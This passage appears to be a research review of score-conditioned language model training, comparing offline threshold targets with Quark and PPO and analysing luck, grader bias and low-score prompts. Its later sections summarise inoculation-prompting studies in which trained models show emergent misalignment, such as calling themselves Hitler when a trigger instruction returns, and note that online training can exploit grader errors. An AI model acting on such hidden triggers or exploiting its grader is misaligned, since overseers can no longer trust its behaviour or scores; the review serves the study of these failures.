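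Li and colleagues report that removing that many thresholds can reduce performance, so the second threshold, or the additional answers that come with it, probably helps. But much of the advantage seems not to require progression, and could come from the wording of the request.

### Asking for more than the highest threshold

If a model has learned what the number in its target means, a user might ask for a higher number than any in training. Li and colleagues tried this with GCSL-bey-NL by multiplying the highest threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24. For example, a factor of 1.04 changes a threshold of 0.85 to "greater than 0.88". As the factor grew, performance improved slightly and then declined, though most settings still did better than most of the other methods in the main experiments.

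The improvement is evidence that the model responds sensibly to a number outside the range of its training targets. However, a request for more than 0.88 does not go beyond the scores of the training answers. The top band, which runs from 0.85 to 1, already contains answers above 0.88, and the model may have favoured the better part of that band.

Some of the larger requests exceeded the maximum score of 1. Multiplying by 1.24 raises thresholds of 0.85 and 0.92 to 1.05 and 1.14, and the lower code threshold of 0.82 to 1.02. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the distance between these requests and the training data, but part of it may come from asking for impossible scores, especially when the same prompt gives the range as 0 to 1.

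In reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues asked Decision Transformer for higher returns in the Atari game Seaquest than any recorded episode had earned, and concluded that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But its final score in that game was only slightly higher than that of imitation without a target.

*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) distinguishes two ways of going beyond recorded behaviour. "Trajectory-level extrapolation" joins parts of different runs into a better one, and "state-level extrapolation" finds a better action in a given situation than any in the data. Decision Transformer had limited success in a simple test of state-level extrapolation. Versions with an additional training signal that favoured better actions rather than likelier ones could choose actions absent from the dataset.

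Likelihood training alone has no such signal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a requested return far above anything in the data "an extrapolation request" and explains that the training objective does not determine how the policy responds to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the requested return is too low, the policy may imitate mediocre runs. A developer can try several settings and score the results, and researchers have also studied methods that set or adapt the requested return automatically.

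### Sampling new answers

Replacing the fixed dataset with one that grows during training is a more dependable way to improve on it. In Quark, the model repeatedly writes new answers when given the highest quality target, and a program scores them and adds them to the training data.

In a simplified version with one prompt, the model learns in each round to imitate the best fifth of its latest answers, and the older answers are discarded. If it imitates them perfectly, the best fifth of its second batch corresponds to the best 4 per cent of the original distribution. After five rounds, its typical answers are ones that the original model would have given about once in 3,000 attempts. Bounded learning applies in every round, but the average that limits the model keeps rising.

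Repeated filtering of a fixed dataset would have the same effect on the average, but it would soon run out of answers. The best fifth of 85,000 answers is 17,000, the best fifth of those is 3,400, and after five rounds 27 remain. New samples keep the training set large. They also come from a model that has already improved, which made a large difference in the Quark experiments of Lu and colleagues.

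Li and colleagues compared their offline method with Quark and PPO on the same Qwen model. The table also includes filtered SFT for reference. The hours in the table are for training on code with a single H100 GPU.

| Training | Average maximum toxicity | Pass rate | Beyond Score | Hours on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.102 | 0.826 | 0.719 | 24.5 |
| Quark | 0.107 | 0.813 | 0.730 | 20.8 |
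| GCSL-bey-NL (threshold, words) | 0.115 | 0.777 | 0.714 | 12.4 |
| Filtered SFT | 0.139 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 11.6 |

The first version of the paper has slightly different figures for PPO and Quark, such as a Beyond Score of 0.722 for Quark, but the methods rank in the same order.

The offline method did worse than PPO and Quark on every measure of quality, though it needed about half of PPO's training time. On toxicity, it achieved about two thirds of PPO's improvement over filtered SFT. On Beyond Score, it trailed Quark by 0.016 and PPO by 0.005, which is less than the reported variation of 0.010 in its own result.

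The gap is clearer in the pass rate. Out of 1,000 programs, PPO would produce about 49 more correct ones than the offline method, and Quark about 36 more. The offline model's correct programs were faster, with an average efficiency of 0.92, against 0.90 for Quark and 0.87 for PPO. The source of the data probably explains these differences. Mercury's solutions all work, so offline training can teach the model which correct programs are fast, but it includes almost no programs that fail. Online training gives the model's own failed programs a score of zero, which teaches it which mistakes to avoid.

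Sampling new answers did not make the models better than the best human solutions either. Quark's Beyond Score of 0.730 is below 0.82, the lower of the two figures for the top threshold. On toxicity, the two online methods were close. PPO was slightly ahead here, but Lu and colleagues found Quark better on GPT-2-large.

Li and colleagues suggest using their threshold targets, written in words, in Quark's loop, which collects new answers from the model in every round. They expect this would let users request progressively higher scores, because each round would add better examples. They have not tested this, so it is unknown whether threshold targets would still help once the model can collect its own data.

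### When new answers are cheap to score

These results favour online training for developers who can score new answers automatically. On code, it took an additional 8 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. That is a modest amount of extra time for several more correct programs in every hundred if many people will use the model. The offline method makes more sense for early trials, or when each test takes minutes or hours instead of seconds.

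The choice is different when a score comes from a person or from an event that nobody can repeat. A shop, for example, can't find out how a customer would rate a new recommendation without making it and waiting. The developer could train a reward model to predict the ratings, but the online method would then optimise the predictions, including their errors. The relevant comparison is then with other offline methods, among which the threshold target stated in words did best.

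An automatic scorer can also become unavailable. When Jigsaw closes Perspective API at the end of 2026, the scores that researchers have already stored will still work as training data for offline methods. PPO and Quark need a score for every new answer, so anyone using them to reduce toxicity will have to switch to another scorer. Developers using offline methods will also need another scorer, but only to test the finished model.

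## When does asking for a high score go wrong?

A quality target is only as informative as the score it is based on. If a poor answer sometimes gets a high score by luck, the model learns to associate that answer with high scores, so asking for a high score makes it more likely. Consistent grading errors cause a different problem, as do the low targets that a model can learn alongside the high ones.

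### Gambles that paid off

*You Can't Count on Luck* illustrates the effect of luck with a game that offers three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the third never gives exactly 1. If the recorded players chose all three equally often, two thirds of the runs that scored 1 used the first action and one third used the second. A policy that imitates those runs chooses the two actions in the same proportions and averages −0.17, although it could score 1 every time by always choosing the first. More data would only make it match these proportions more closely.

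The same can happen with text. Suppose a log contains two answers to a prompt, each appearing equally often. Answer S always scores 0.8. Answer T deserves 0.5 and usually gets it, but one time in ten the grader mistakenly gives it 1.0. The table shows what a model learns with unlimited data.

| Training | Share of answer S | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No weights or target | 50% | 0.65 |
| Weight equal to the score $r$ | 59% | 0.68 |
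| Weight $\exp(r/0.2)$ | 68% | 0.70 |
| Weight $\exp(r/0.05)$ | 15% | 0.55 |
| Target "at least 0.8" | 91% | 0.77 |
| Target "at least 0.9" | 0% | 0.50 |

Only T reaches 0.9, so a model asked for at least 0.9 always gives T. This raises the chance of a score above 0.9 from 5 to 10 per cent, but the answers are worse on average than those from plain imitation. A threshold target favours the answer most likely to clear the threshold, while weighting by the score favours the answer with the highest average score.

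Weighting is not always safer, because steep exponential weights count the few lucky scores so heavily that T dominates again, and filtered SFT with a cutoff of 0.9 would train only on T. The best result in the table comes from the lower target. Li and colleagues set their thresholds by percentile, which would put the highest one at 0.8 in this example because only 5 per cent of the answers score 1.0. Percentiles stop helping once lucky answers make up most of the top band.

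None of this happens when a model writes a single answer and a fixed, accurate scorer grades it, because the same answer then always gets the same, correct score. Mercury's tests of whether a program works come close to this. Luck matters more when the scores come from people, whose ratings vary with mood and strictness, or from a language model that samples its scores. It also matters when the outcome depends on more than what the model writes. A conversation depends on the user's replies too, and a coding agent that never makes backups will get high scores whenever nothing goes wrong.

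When the only outcomes are success and failure, conditioning a single decision on success can't lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the example of two levers that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If the player in the recorded data pulled both equally often, conditioning on success raises the average success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Always pulling the better lever would give 50.5 per cent, so conditioning closes only 1 per cent of the gap.

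### Asking for an average instead

*You Can't Count on Luck* also proves when a policy can reliably deliver what a command asks for. With unlimited data, it can do so for an outcome $z$ only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the $a$'s are the actions before it. In words, knowing that a run ended in $z$ must add nothing to what the actions already reveal about the chance events along the way. "Earned 1 in the game" fails this test, because it reveals that any gamble in the run must have paid off.

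The proposed method, ESPER, sorts runs into groups according to the player's behaviour and labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own. A second network checks that the groups contain no information about luck. In the gambling game, ESPER scored 1.0, the maximum, and Decision Transformer scored −0.02. Against a randomised opponent in Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99 and Decision Transformer 0.80, and in the puzzle game 2048 they scored 0.81 and 0.57. Conservative Q-learning, the value-based method, scored 1.0 in the gambling game, 0.61 in Connect Four and 0.70 in 2048.

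For scored text, a simpler version of this remedy is to grade each answer several times and use the average. With three independent grades per answer and a target of at least 0.8, T's share in the example would fall from 9 to about 3 per cent. This requires three times as much grading, and it isn't possible when the score is a customer's single rating of a purchase.

### How rare can the requested score be?

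Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how randomness and rarity combine. Let $f$ be the return that the command requests and $J$ the average return that the policy achieves. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

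Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the probability that an action has anything but its usual result. If $\epsilon$ is small, the environment is nearly deterministic. The *coverage*, $\alpha$, is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested return, taken at the starting situation where that share is smallest. The requested return must also fall by each reward the policy earns, as the return-to-go in Decision Transformer does.

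If a whole answer counts as one action, $H$ is 1. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If a fifth of the recorded answers reached the requested score, the achieved score can fall short by at most 0.007. If only one in a thousand did, it can fall short by up to about 1, the full range of scores. The same small amount of noise is harmless when the target is common but can ruin the result when it is rare, because lucky accidents then make up a larger share of the examples that reached it. This is another reason to be wary of Hu and colleagues' request for a reward five standard deviations above the average.

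The theorem requires coverage for every prompt, not just on average, so it guarantees nothing for provocative prompts that almost never get an answer in the top band.

Sometimes no target works well. Suppose one kind of answer succeeds 99 per cent of the time but makes up only 1 per cent of the log, and another succeeds 1 per cent of the time and makes up the other 99 per cent. Each kind accounts for half of the successes, so a model asked for a success gives the better kind only half the time. A method that estimated the average success of each kind would always choose the better one.

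Brandfonbrener and colleagues also studied learning from limited data. Part of their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They found a similar rate for imitating the best runs, the counterpart of filtered SFT. They note that a model can use low-scoring runs to learn about high-scoring ones if it is simple and structured enough to generalise across returns. Li and colleagues hope for the same benefit from training on several thresholds.

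These results concern a single round of training. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analysed methods that keep collecting and relabelling new runs. They prove that such a method converges to optimal behaviour when every action has a fixed result, and stays near the optimum when the environment is close enough to deterministic. In less deterministic environments, a tiny change in the probabilities of an action's results can make the success rate jump. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and do not account for errors from neural networks or small samples. Generating a single answer for a fixed scorer is again the favourable case, since adding a token to a text always has the same result.

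### When several goals share one set of data

Repeated rounds can also do harm by mixing data from different goals. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, split each round of goal-conditioned imitation into two steps. The averaging step pools the policy's behaviour under all its commands, and the improvement step then favours the actions in that pool that more often led to the goal. The averaging step can hurt performance more than the improvement step helps it.

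For example, suppose a robot can move left, which always ends at A, or right, which ends at A or B with equal probability. When its owner asks for A, the current policy moves left 90 per cent of the time and reaches A 95 per cent of the time. When she asks for B, it moves right 90 per cent of the time. If she asks for each equally often, the pooled data contain as many left moves as right ones. All the left moves and half of the right moves end at A, so a policy trained on the relabelled data moves left only two thirds of the time when asked for A. Its success rate falls from 95 to 83 per cent.

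In Eysenbach and colleagues' own example the loss is 13 per cent, and they prove that further rounds can make a policy worse each time. Their correction trains a second policy, $\pi_N$, on the same data without goals, which measures the pooled behaviour so that the method can divide it out:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

where $\beta$ is the policy from before the round and $\pi$ is the result of ordinary goal-conditioned imitation. In the example, the corrected policy would move left about 95 per cent of the time when asked for A and reach it about 97 per cent of the time.

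On the robot tasks from the original GCSL paper, the median improvement from the correction was only 3 per cent. It rose to 149 per cent when the researchers made some actions much more common than others, and to 62 per cent when they made some goals much more common. They suggest that the usual benchmarks may be accidentally easy for the uncorrected method because the data are so evenly spread.

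This problem hardly affects Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment, because the untuned model wrote the answers without any target, so there were no separate behaviours to average. Eysenbach and colleagues show that in this situation a perfectly trained conditioned policy is at least as good at reaching its goal as the policy that produced the data. Their analysis also exempts loops that collect new data under only one command, and Quark comes close to this by always sampling with its best token. The risk is greater for a product whose users request many different scores and whose developer retrains it on the resulting logs.

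### Good parts of different attempts

Conditioning on a final result also makes it hard to combine a good beginning from one attempt with a good ending from another. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two recorded routes, one from $s_0$ through $s_2$ to $s_3$ and the other from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to the goal $g$. A traveller at $s_0$ could reach $g$ by switching routes at $s_2$, but no recorded route from $s_0$ ends at $g$. The move from $s_0$ to $s_2$ appears in the data only as a way to reach $s_3$, so a policy asked to reach $g$ may choose a different and useless move.

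A value-based method can work backwards. It learns that $s_2$ is a good state because $g$ is one step away, and then that moving from $s_0$ to $s_2$ is good. Conditioned imitation needs whole runs in which every action was right, and these can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a four-state example with no randomness in which the number of runs needed to prefer the better first action grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, reaching ten billion runs at 20 steps.

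For code, one program might use a fast algorithm but have a bug, while another is correct but slow. Neither deserves a high score, so neither can serve as a training example for a high target, although together they contain everything a fast, correct program needs. Working backwards is also harder with text, because the state is everything written so far and two answers seldom pass through the same state. A language model may still combine the two programs' strengths using what it learned in pretraining, but the training loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

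Lei and colleagues' remedy, GCReinSL, gives the policy a second input, the estimated chance of reaching the goal. A network first estimates this chance for each recorded action. Training then uses *expectile regression*, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates, to find the highest chance available in each situation. After training, the policy receives that highest chance along with the goal. In the example, the move towards $s_2$ has a chance of 1/2 and the useless move has a chance of 0, so the policy is given 1/2 and moves towards $s_2$.

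GCReinSL reportedly did better than earlier supervised methods on tests that require joining routes. However, it brings back the estimate of future success that goal-conditioned imitation had removed. For a language model, the equivalent would be a network that predicts the final score from an unfinished answer.

### The grader's mistakes become part of the target

Averaging several grades removes random error but not a consistent bias, like the one that led Perspective API to score "I am a gay man" as toxic. Suppose a grader gives harmless answers 0.95 but takes off 0.2 if they mention gay people, as half of them do. The harmless answers that mention gay people then score 0.75, so a target of at least 0.85 excludes them all. Weighting answers by score would still give them 44 per cent of the total weight.

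If a grader rates text as more toxic when it mentions gay people, a model trained on its scores learns to avoid the subject. If the training includes low interval targets, the model also learns that mentioning gay people is part of what makes text toxic. A target in words may add to the confusion, because it describes the score as a measure of toxicity while the examples reflect what the grader counts as toxic.

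Li and colleagues criticise online methods for relying on reward models that can misrepresent what users want. Offline training has the same weakness if its scores come from an automatic grader. But in a fixed dataset, the grader's mistakes are limited to the answers already there, while an online method keeps generating new answers that can exploit the grader in new ways.

If a developer knows about a bias, describing it in the training prompts may help. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data by adding a sentence to the training prompts saying that reviews about ambiance have higher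 ratings, and leaving it out of the test prompts. Sentences about the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. The experiment did not use quality targets, and the method can't help with a bias that nobody has noticed.

### Asking for a low score

A model trained on every score band also learns to produce bad answers on request. Luo and colleagues' model solved far fewer mathematics problems when its prompt contained harsh criticism. With a toxicity dataset, a prompt that targets the lowest score band asks the model for text as toxic as the worst in the log.

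Threshold targets are safer in this respect because a low threshold leads to the usual mix of answers rather than only bad ones. In the earlier example of five equally common answers scoring from 0.1 to 0.9, a request for exactly 0.1 produces the worst answer every time. A request for at least 0.1 produces all five equally often, with an average score of 0.5.

Goal filtering goes further, because it keeps both the low targets and the worst answers out of training. It also improved quality in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it would have a greater downside for methods that benefit from poor examples, as Quark and Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining seemed to.

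A developer who wants to keep the poor examples can restrict the label instead. If the targets are special tokens, a company that runs the model on its own servers can remove them from users' input and always insert the highest one. Lu and colleagues suggested deleting the low tokens from the model. Neither measure works well for targets in ordinary words, which a user can rephrase. Once the parameters are public, anyone can write any prompt or train the model further. Restricting the label also fails if the bad behaviour appears without a low label.

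### Does behaviour stay behind its label?

The best evidence on this comes from research on *inoculation prompting*, the method that Wichers and colleagues used on restaurant reviews. When training data show an unwanted behaviour, a developer adds an instruction asking for that behaviour to every prompt. The developer wants the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction and not show it when the instruction is absent. A low quality target also describes bad behaviour and comes before an example of it.

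Inoculation often reduces the behaviour under ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried, such as a request for a very mean and disrespectful response, led to less harassment than the baseline. The baseline used plain prompts in training and asked for respectful replies afterwards. The fifth instruction, which asked for a response that would trigger a moderation system, did not work. Across most of their experiments, instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training suppressed it better afterwards.

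Inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour, however. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to obey requests for it, although the Reddit model wrote less harassing replies even when asked to be mean. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

A separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well when given no instruction, but "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write secure code" also did so to some extent.

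Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found more of these unintended triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally led it to call itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to a question about its name, but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without an instruction, seven of the ten trained models called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100 per cent among the nine models in which inoculation had worked. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to call themselves Hitler at substantial rates. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

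Leakage was often lower when the model had written its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the model was then given the exact training instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model had. After it was trained on its own answers, harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. These results are mildly reassuring for Li and colleagues' toxicity data, which the model wrote itself, but less so for logs of text written by people.

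Similar wording is an unreliable guide to which prompts will act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculated versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with the instruction used in training. The study compared the model's internal activations just before it answered with those it had during training. The similarity of these activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt brought back the behaviour, against 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. These are correlations from one family of models, so they don't establish that the activations cause the behaviour.

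A special token does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training with an invented "quarantine" token in the prompts for unsafe examples, much as Quark marks its worst answers. All three test prompts raised misalignment above its default level. Replacing the token with ordinary English synonyms, or negating the instruction, often still brought out the behaviour, though the effect's strength varied greatly between training runs.

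Quality targets should have one advantage over inoculation. Inoculated models usually see one instruction attached to all the harmful examples, with no contrasting instruction attached to good ones. A model trained on interval targets sees both, and it can lower its loss only by telling them apart. But the targets for good and bad answers may differ only by a number, and the inoculation results suggest that models can respond more to an instruction's form than to its meaning. None of these papers tested score labels, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply here.

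*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible countermeasure. After inoculation, the researchers put the training instruction back in the prompt and train the model to answer as it does without the instruction. A developer could do the same with low quality targets once they are no longer needed for training, since hardly any user needs the model to follow them. Before release, the developer would also have to test the model with no target, with low targets in various wordings, and with harmless prompts that resemble them.
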